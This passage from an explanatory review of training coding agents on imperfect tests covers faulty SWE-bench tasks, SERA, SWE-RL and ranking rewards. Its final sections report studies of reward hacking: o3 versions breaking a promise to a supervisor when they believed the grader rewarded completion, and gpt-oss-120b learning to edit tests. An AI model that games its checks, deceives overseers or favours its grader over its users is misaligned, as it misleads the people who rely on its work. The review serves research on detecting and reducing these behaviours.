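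One pandas issue, for example, asks for a warning about an outdated way of passing JSON text but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test requires the original developer's sentence word for word. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only the wording test. GRPO's standard formula gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the update reinforces the developer's wording and penalizes four attempts that did what the issue asked.

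To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues disabled the faulty checks on 20 of these tasks and ran the remaining tests on patches that had received no reward. About 30% of these patches passed.

A common filter drops the tasks that a model never solves. It would remove 40% of the faulty tasks in this sample, but those tasks account for only 4% of the faulty tasks' groups with differing rewards.

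### Do audited tasks train a better agent?

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO three times on each of four sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets had nearly the same difficulty and shared 314 tasks. In the filtered set, other tasks from the same pool replaced the 77 that the model had never solved.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain (points) |
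|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |
| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

Training on audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points more than training on the original tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and by 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro. The gains from individual runs overlap between the two groups on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks.

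The difference emerged late in training. On 100 separate development tasks, models trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps, then fell to 48.0% by step 80. Models trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%. The table uses each run's best checkpoint on the development tasks, so it does not fully show this decline.

Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no gain on average, although one poor run accounts for much of that result. By contrast, Du and colleagues' agent improved only when they screened their tasks by pass rate, but 73% of their unscreened tasks were never-solved, compared with 15% of the original set here. When most groups would otherwise have equal rewards, screening by pass rate can save a lot of computing without making the remaining rewards more accurate.

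It isn't clear which part of the audit helped. The audited set had fewer misleading groups, and the model could solve its hardest tasks. Only 42 of its tasks had a repaired description, so the experiment mainly tests removing and replacing faulty tasks. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. A single model's first rating matched the final verdict on 91% to 95% of tasks, but nobody has tested whether this cheaper check would be enough to improve training.

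#### Stricter tests made no clear difference

For the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. On those 143 tasks, the training reward fell by 13 points. It fell by about as much when the team applied the new tests to patches from models trained without them, so the models trained with them had barely adapted to the stricter standard.

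Their benchmark scores didn't change detectably either. But the benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them would not necessarily score higher. Arctic-SWE, a project from the same period, reports a gain from strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks, but the result comes from single training runs.

### Errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified still has these problems despite human screening. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that found tests rejecting correct fixes in most of the tasks that models often fail. Another team wrote stricter tests, which rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed the benchmark. While preparing their own test set, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent can solve two of 400 tasks without changing anything. The harder SWE-bench Pro has similar faults. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks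 were broken, and Zhang and colleagues used a later, revised version.

If a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, an agent can pass only by guessing the detail, inferring it from habit, or having seen the fix in its training data. The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect some of each. Faulty tasks distort comparisons between training methods less if they affect both methods equally, which is plausible but untested.

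### The same errors in RFT and DPO

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with RFT or DPO, but how each method uses the test results suggests what would happen. The eight attempts at the pandas warning can serve as an example.

RFT would keep the two passing attempts and discard the four that failed only because of their wording. It would lose four good examples but, unlike GRPO, would not teach the model to avoid them. The model would still learn something odd from the two passing attempts if the tests consistently select patches that happen to match unstated details. In another moto task, the only rewarded attempt in 40 had also changed a second function not mentioned in the issue.

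DPO could form 12 pairs from the two passes and six failures. In eight of them, the rejected attempt would be one of the four that did what the issue asked. A false positive creates the opposite problem by putting a wrong patch on the preferred side. The effect of a pair depends on which of its labels are wrong:

| Patch that passed | Patch that failed | What the model learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|
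| correct | wrong | the correct fix, as intended |
| correct | correct | a detail the issue doesn't require |
| wrong | wrong | a mistake that the tests miss |
| wrong | correct | the wrong patch |

Only the last pair is reversed, and it requires both kinds of error on the same task. If a faulty test rejects every attempt, neither RFT nor DPO gets any training data from that task.

Wrong labels could also do harm for longer in DPO than in GRPO, because DPO usually uses the same pairs throughout training. If a pair's labels are reversed and the model keeps favoring the correct patch, DPO will keep pushing it strongly toward the incorrect one.

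When a wrong patch passes the tests (a false positive), RFT trains the model to imitate the attempt that produced it. If about a quarter of passing patches are wrong, such attempts could make up a substantial share of the training set. The harm may still be small for a weak student model, since the one Slinko and colleagues trained learned almost as much from failed attempts as from passing ones.

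### SERA: imitating attempts that nobody has tested

If bad demonstrations do little harm, developers may not need tests for imitation at all. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, built a training method on this idea. It needs a teacher model and repositories, but no bugs to insert and no tests to run:

1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that it has a certain type of bug, one of 51 types. The teacher explores the code and makes a change, which may be a refactoring rather than a bug fix.
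2. It writes a description of the change in the style of a pull request.
3. It starts again from the original code and tries to reproduce the change using only the description.
4. A program calculates what share of the first patch's lines also appear in the second.

If the first patch changed ten lines and the second contains six of them, the score is 0.6. The researchers call any attempt that scores between 0 and 1 *softly verified*. An attempt can score high and still be wrong, because the first patch was never tested either.

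They then varied the minimum score for including a trajectory, using up to 7,400 trajectories. Requiring a perfect match gave no clear benefit over accepting everything, so they trained their main models without a minimum. However, they used only three random seeds per setting, and they estimated that reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 15. Wang, Hou and colleagues found that filtering by tests improved results by about one point, so the two results are compatible.

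The trajectories' content mattered far more than whether their patches were correct. When Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept only its tool calls, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

#### Is imitation really 26 times cheaper?

The full method raised Qwen3-32B from 24.4% to 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, with GLM-4.6 as the teacher and a context of 32,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the model scored 54.2%. The researchers also compared costs with two agents trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, assuming $2 per H100 GPU-hour. The SERA figures in the table use a weaker teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, running on their own hardware, and include both data generation and training:

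| Agent | Teacher | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-SWE-32B | none | 39.4% | $9,202 |
| DeepSWE | none | 42.2% | $18,360 |
| SERA, 1,500 trajectories | GLM-4.5-Air | 38.9% | $280 |
| SERA, 4,200 trajectories | GLM-4.5-Air | 41.8% | $784 |
| SERA, 16,000 trajectories | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | $2,987 |

Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to results like these and estimate that SERA would match SA-SWE-32B for $352, making it 26 times cheaper. But SERA learned by copying a teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, that already solved 50.5% of the benchmark, while SA-SWE-32B learned without one. The $352 doesn't include the cost of creating that teacher. The comparison is useful to a developer who can download a good teacher, but it doesn't show that imitation is the more efficient way to acquire a new ability. Shen and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve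 the strongest models, which have no better model to copy.

The method is also practical for private code, which often has few tests. The researchers trained a model on 8,000 trajectories from the Django web framework and estimated that using that many costs about $1,300. The model solved 52.2% of the benchmark's Django tasks, compared with 51.2% for its teacher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

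### SWE-RL: rewarding similarity to the human fix

Unlike SERA, GRPO can't skip judging attempts, because it needs a reward for each one. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) calculated the reward without running any code, by comparing the text of the model's patch with that of the human fix. A standard Python function scored their similarity from 0 to 1, and answers in the wrong format received −1.

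This made a large amount of data usable. The team downloaded 4.6 million repositories and reduced their history to about 11 million pull requests, from which they selected bug fixes linked to an issue. During training, the model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received the issue and the full text of the files the human developer had changed, along with some relevant files the developer had left unchanged. It wrote its edits in a single response rather than acting as an agent.

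Training took 1,600 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 responses per problem, for a total of 819,200 responses. With test-based rewards, every response would have needed a working environment.

To isolate the effect on writing fixes, Wei and colleagues gave each model the correct files for SWE-bench Verified:

| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Correctly formatted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one response | 12.2% | 5.4% |
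| Untrained, majority vote of 20 | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| GRPO with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from learning the format, which fine-tuning taught just as well. GRPO still scored 5.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model, with slightly worse formatting. The fine-tuning was fairly similar to RFT, since it used edits that Llama itself had written for the same pull requests and that the team had filtered using the human fixes. But the training data also included general coding and conversation examples, and the two methods used different numbers of attempts.

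Although training did not require tests, the whole system used tests written by the model to help choose one of 500 patches for each issue. Its published score of 41.0% is therefore not comparable with a single attempt by a coding agent. With 20 patches per issue, the system scored 33.6%.

#### What similarity gets wrong

A similarity reward can give credit to some correct patches that tests reject. For example, a pandas patch with a differently worded warning could still get most of the reward. But a correct fix that looks different from the human one gets little, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage the model from exploring other solutions. A wrong patch can also score well. In the DeepChem task, the fix adds one line, so a patch with one wrong variable name could look almost identical and still not work.

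Shen and colleagues found a very strong correlation between line overlap with the human fix and the share of issues solved, across 1,036 benchmark evaluations. This shows that better models tend to write patches closer to the human ones. The correlation is weaker evidence that similarity can be used to identify which of eight attempts by the same model is correct, as GRPO requires.

Partial credit is important to this approach. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact copies of the human fix, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

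### Ranking attempts that all fail

Developers can also use the human fix to supplement tests rather than replace them. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the human fix to the model being trained and had it compare pairs of its own failed attempts, judging which had made more progress. They turned these judgments into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15 for the failed attempts, while passing attempts still earned 1.

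On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3-14B's score from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. Qwen3-32B gained 1.1 points. Only the evaluations were repeated, so some of the differences could come from chance in training. But random rewards of the same size did not produce the same gains, which suggests that the rankings were informative.

Having a judge rank the attempts could also help on tasks with faulty tests, because a ranking could give some credit to a correct patch that the tests had rejected. In the GRPO runs on original SWE-Gym tasks, 69% of the groups in which every attempt failed came from tasks with faulty tests. But the judge can see the human fix, so it could also favor patches that copy that fix's arbitrary details.

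### Can training teach a model to please its grader?

A model that learns from imperfect tests may become better at passing them without becoming better at the task. This is *reward hacking*. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how it can grow when the tests accept all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that pass and $q$ the share of those passes that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is

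$$p_{\text{correct}} = p\,(1-q)$$

If half of an agent's attempts pass the tests and 26% of the passing attempts are wrong, 37% of all attempts are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 60% but the share of passing attempts that are wrong grows to 40%, only 36% of all attempts are correct, so the agent has become slightly worse even though its reward has risen.

Two mechanisms can raise $q$. First, wrong passes contribute more to the update as they become more common. Second, changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may increase the probability of wrong passes even more. Neither mechanism has to dominate. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, $q$ showed no sign of growing, and stricter tests rejected about 19% of passing patches throughout training.

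Moya and colleagues also proved that developers cannot detect the problem from the training record alone. If the tests accept two different patches and only one is correct, training produces the same record whichever patch is correct, so no analysis of the rewards can tell them apart. Developers need information from outside the tests. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the reward rose, and independently checking some of the accepted answers reversed the decline.

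Some developers already add such checks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that examines patches that pass the tests and gives zero reward to any it identifies as a hack. Other judges assess whether tasks that no attempt solves are hard or have broken tests.

#### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

Besides learning particular tricks, a model might start to act on what it believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using models without safety training from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3.

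The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotes in code and users prefer single quotes, while the other learns the reverse. If both copies then tend to write what they were taught the grader prefers, that version follows the grader's preferences over its users'.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less consistent on agentic exercises. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

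In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. This evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, and OpenAI's training may differ from GRPO in important ways. But a similar pattern appeared in gpt-oss-120b after another group trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average shift towards the coding style the grader supposedly preferred grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

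#### Would RFT or DPO have the same effect?

Højmark and colleagues did not train comparison models with RFT or DPO on the same rewards. In theory, RFT might amplify reward hacking less. If a model perfectly imitated its passing attempts at a task, the proportion of wrong patches among its passes would stay the same, because the tests cannot separate wrong patches that pass from correct ones. Real training is less exact, and small shifts could accumulate over several rounds of sampling new attempts.

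Imitation can teach a model to please its grader if the examples show it doing so. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept the attempts that followed the grader's wishes, removed any mention of the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on them. This is RFT with a different filter, and the resulting model strongly favored the grader.

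Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data can help. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges, researchers deleted every hacking attempt from that data, and hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed.

There is less evidence on DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking, but its rewards came from a learned model instead of tests. Its check for hacking also relied on scores from general benchmarks, such as school mathematics, which would not show whether a model does what the user wants or what the grader rewards. Chaudhry's matched runs of RFT and GRPO compared only accuracy. No published experiment appears to have trained one model with each of the three methods on the same test results and then measured how far each version puts satisfying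 the grader ahead of doing what the user wants.
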